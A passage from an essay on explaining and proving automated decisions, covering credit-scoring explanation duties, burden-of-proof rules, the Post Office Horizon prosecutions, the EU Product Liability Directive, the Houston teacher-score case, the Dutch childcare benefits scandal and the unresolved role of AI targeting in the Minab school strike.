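Lenders may try to meet these duties by sending applicants the output of an explanation method such as SHAP. Górski thinks this would usually fail the people the law is meant to protect. Górski cites studies, including some of his own, which found that lawyers and other users without machine-learning expertise did not know how to interpret such explanations. Górski argues that if companies may send them anyway, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations comply formally but recipients learn nothing they can use.

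Górski therefore reads "explanation" in these laws broadly, to include the kind of justification people expect from a judge. The Consumer Credit Directive offers some support for this reading, since it requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Górski also relies on guidelines for the GDPR, under which companies should explain which categories of data they used and why these were relevant. The guidelines focus on the model's role in the whole procedure and do not require companies to describe its calculations.

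Some regulators already expect companies to explain automated decisions. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. According to Górski, the Berlin authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision.

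*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company directors. Each area needs explanations with different properties, and current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The main problems are that an explanation may misrepresent what the model did, and that the methods give too little indication of how much confidence to place in the result.

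The two criticisms lead to different remedies. If Górski is right, even a perfectly accurate list of Shapley values would be inadequate, and lenders should focus on writing better reasons. If the main problem is accuracy, well-written reasons could make matters worse by persuading an applicant to accept a false account of the decision.

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports part of each position. The court ruled out complex formulas, agreeing with Górski that technical detail can fail to inform. But it also required companies to describe the procedure they actually applied, so a justification written afterwards without checking what the system did would not be enough. Górski's proposal works best as an addition to a factual account. The lender should first establish from its record that the bureau reported two missed payments and that these decided the outcome, and then explain to the applicant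 why it treats them as grounds for refusal. If she has missed only one, she can dispute the fact without having to argue about the policy.

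## Who bears the consequences when a decision cannot be reconstructed

When a refused applicant sues a lender that can't establish what its system did, the applicant usually loses because she bears the burden of proof. In most civil cases, this means she must show the court that the facts her claim depends on are more likely true than not. If nobody has evidence either way, her claim fails.

A lender might face claims of $10,000 each from 100 rejected loan applicants who say it held a stranger's missed payment against them. If 40 of them are right but none of the 100 has evidence of their own, the outcomes depend on the lender's records and on which side must prove what.

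| | 40 true claims | 60 false claims | Lender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Succeed | Fail | $400,000 |
| No records, applicants must prove the error | Fail | Fail | $0 |
| No records, lender must disprove the error | Succeed | Succeed | $1,000,000 |

Without records, each claim has a 40 percent chance of being true, which is too low for any applicant to win. Reversing the burden of proof compensates the 40 applicants with valid claims, but also the 60 without. The court makes mistakes under either rule, and the burden of proof determines whether applicants or the lender suffer from them. It also affects whether the lender keeps records, because complete records cost it $400,000 in successful claims under the usual rule but save it $600,000 under the reversed rule.

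Courts can sometimes assume that evidence a party destroyed was unfavourable to it. But when electronic records are lost, US federal courts can tell a jury to assume this only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule does not help an applicant if the lender deleted her file on a routine schedule or never recorded the bureau's data.

The law can also shift the burden with a presumption, a fact that courts accept until somebody provides evidence against it. A presumption about an automated decision can favour either side.

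### Presuming that the computer worked

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

The presumption helped the state-owned Post Office to prosecute subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches. Their accounts were on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most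 of them after Horizon came into use in 1996.

Although the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, in practice a subpostmaster who blamed the software had to find evidence of a fault, and she could see only her own screen. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over £74,000 that Horizon showed as missing from her branch. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for the system's underlying data but received only part.

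In 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

Much of the evidence had existed all along, but the prosecution's side held it. BCS, the British professional body for computing, quotes the Ministry of Justice's view that the injustices came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", which a different presumption would not have prevented. This is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor can hide faults under any rule. But a prosecutor who has to prove that software worked must produce some evidence, which the defence can then test.

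Section 69 of a 1984 English statute required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the requirement removed because prosecutions might fail on technicalities. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

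However, Section 69 might not have protected many subpostmasters. In 1993, the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could probably have met that standard for Horizon.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that courts have stretched the presumption of reliability too far, because it properly applies only to types of instrument that they already recognise as generally trustworthy. There is no agreement among computer scientists that all software is reliable, so courts have no basis for presuming it.

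### Where reform stands

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It had not announced a decision by February 2026, when several members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she warned that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because they hear computer evidence such as text messages, emails and medical records every day.

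The peers returned in March with a narrower proposal, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. Courts would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. I think this answers the minister's objection well, since few defendants could reasonably dispute the software behind a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. The peers withdrew the proposal after the government chose to act through court rules instead.

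Those rules will probably do much less. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. One of these requires proof that information a person supplied to a computer was accurate. Such proof would not expose a bug that turned accurate entries into a false total. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, in force since October 5, left the relevant part of the rules unchanged, and the presumption remains.

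Some postmasters' cases are also unresolved. Parallel Parliament reports that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the floppy-disk system that some branches used before Horizon. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. When campaigners first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office said it had no information on the system. In February 2025, the government announced a review of prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. It has yet to appoint a reviewer, according to UK Parliament's *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026), a motion MPs tabled on November 26.

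A more workable reform might vary the burden with the type of system. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposes three levels of scrutiny, the highest for complex probabilistic systems and the lowest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The prosecution would bear the burden of proof.

American rule-makers have considered a general test of reliability. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggested that someone who can't explain a machine-learning output could instead show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. The committee postponed its proposed rule for further study in May 2026. A Utah rule on machine-generated evidence had already taken effect in March.

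A low error rate can be misleading in a prosecution, because prosecutors only bring cases where something appears to be wrong. If accounting software wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, a network of 12,000 branches will have about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 subpostmasters also steal money each year, about half of all shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99 percent of the time. A court needs the records of the particular branch to determine whether its shortfall came from theft or a software error.

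### Presuming a defect

The EU has taken the opposite approach for harmful products. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and lets courts presume that a product was defective. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026.

As an example, a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, and she sues the manufacturer. She still has to prove that the shuttle was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

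1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness who saw that the shuttle did not slow down.
2. She can then have the court order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, which might include sensor recordings and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
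3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the shuttle was defective. It also presumes this if she proves that the shuttle violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or that an obvious malfunction caused the accident.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind that such defects typically cause.
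5. If she still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fifth step matters most for AI. The directive's preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty for a claimant. But the directive does not specify how likely a defect has to be. If national courts require it to be more likely than not, the claimant will gain little, because she would have had to prove that anyway.

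The third step has a gap where records are missing. A manufacturer has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so one that never recorded the sensor data could argue that it has nothing to hand over. The preamble partly closes this gap by saying that a product can count as violating safety requirements if it lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. This works only where a law requires logs, and the AI Act's logging duties for systems built into regulated products do not start until August 2028.

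The directive covers only products that reach the market after it starts to apply. Older ones remain under a 1985 directive that has none of these presumptions. Each member state also has to write the new rules into its own law. If a state is late, the cyclist generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

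The directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Its preamble excludes claims for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, not at organisations that use their products. An applicant wrongly refused a loan therefore cannot claim compensation under it.

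A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped her. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including some for discrimination. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the provider or user refused, the court could have presumed a breach of their duty of care. In some cases, it could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants therefore depend on national law and on the GDPR, which at least requires a company to be able to show that it handled personal data properly.

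### Whether a presumption is unfair to careful operators

The main objection to such presumptions is that they punish organisations for using complicated technology. A shuttle manufacturer may test thoroughly, keep every log and disclose all of it, and still be unable to explain why a neural network failed to recognise one cyclist. Under the fifth step, a court could then presume a defect because of a difficulty the manufacturer did not create and cannot remove. The manufacturer might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial, or delay a product that would have prevented more injuries than it caused.

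The usual reply is that the operator alone decides what to record. The cyclist cannot install a recorder in somebody else's shuttle, and a loan applicant cannot save the file that the credit bureau sent the lender. If someone must lose because evidence is missing, it should be the party that could easily have preserved it. In the example of the 100 applicants, a lender with complete records could defeat all 60 false claims even under the reversed burden, so it would risk much less than a lender with poor records.

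EU law applied this reasoning long before modern AI. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, employees couldn't tell how the company set their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate.

I find the reply convincing for facts that could have been logged, such as which data the system received and which version ran. It is weaker for questions that logging cannot resolve, such as why a network gave a certain output. It also fails when the evidence belongs to someone else. A small lender that rents a vendor's model may not be able to record the model's version or random numbers, however careful it is. A fair rule would presume against an organisation on facts it could reasonably have recorded, and require more from the claimant on everything else. The directive partly does this, because the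 claimant must still show that a defect is likely when the technology is too complex for her to prove one.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Public bodies can also lose a case without any presumption if a court decides that a procedure nobody can check is itself unlawful. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved and could dismiss those with low ratings. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software and method secret. The teachers' expert had limited access to the system and could not replicate the scores.

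The district did not verify the scores either. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because each teacher's score depended on other teachers' results, and recalculating one score could change the others.

In May 2017, a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the teachers' procedural due process claim could go to trial. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's property, including a job protected by a contract, without a fair procedure. The judge reasoned that a score might be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. They did not first have to prove that any particular score was wrong, which would have been impossible without the records.

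The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for decisions. He also did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

This remedy handles the conflict between secrecy and fairness well, because a public body can still buy secret software but cannot use it to dismiss people. The district settled later in 2017, before trial, and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the constitutional guarantee does not apply to private employers.

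### Families who could not read their files

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as if they had committed fraud or made serious errors when claiming childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 to 2019, the authority used a learned risk model to choose applications for closer checks. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. It also found that the officials who checked the selected applications were not told why the model had given a high score, so they could not have told a parent the reason.

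The families knew even less. Many could not find out what they had done wrong or which document was missing, although they had to prove they were entitled to the money. Some eventually obtained their files, but officials had blacked out page after page. The authority also kept a secret list of people it suspected of fraud, who did not know they were on it.

The model was only part of the problem. Officials also opened group investigations on weak suspicions, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. A perfect record of the risk scores could have shown much earlier that the authority was selecting people partly by nationality, but it would not have changed the repayment rule.

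In December 2020, a month before it resigned over the scandal, the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, whatever the exact loss, because individual assessments were taking too long. This settled part of the uncertainty in the families' favour, at taxpayers' expense. Parents who had lost more still had to go through a slow individual assessment.

### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on the country that began on February 28, 2026. Nobody has yet established publicly how the school came to be hit. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

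The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

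These statements fit very different accounts of what happened. The system might have proposed the school as a target based on old imagery, or people might have chosen it without the system's help. In either case, a human could have made the final decision, after a careful check or hardly any. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

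To decide between these accounts, an investigator would need to know how old the imagery was, what Maven displayed, who received the warnings and who approved the strike. The families have little chance of getting those records through an American court, because federal law bars most claims for damages against the government over wartime combat.
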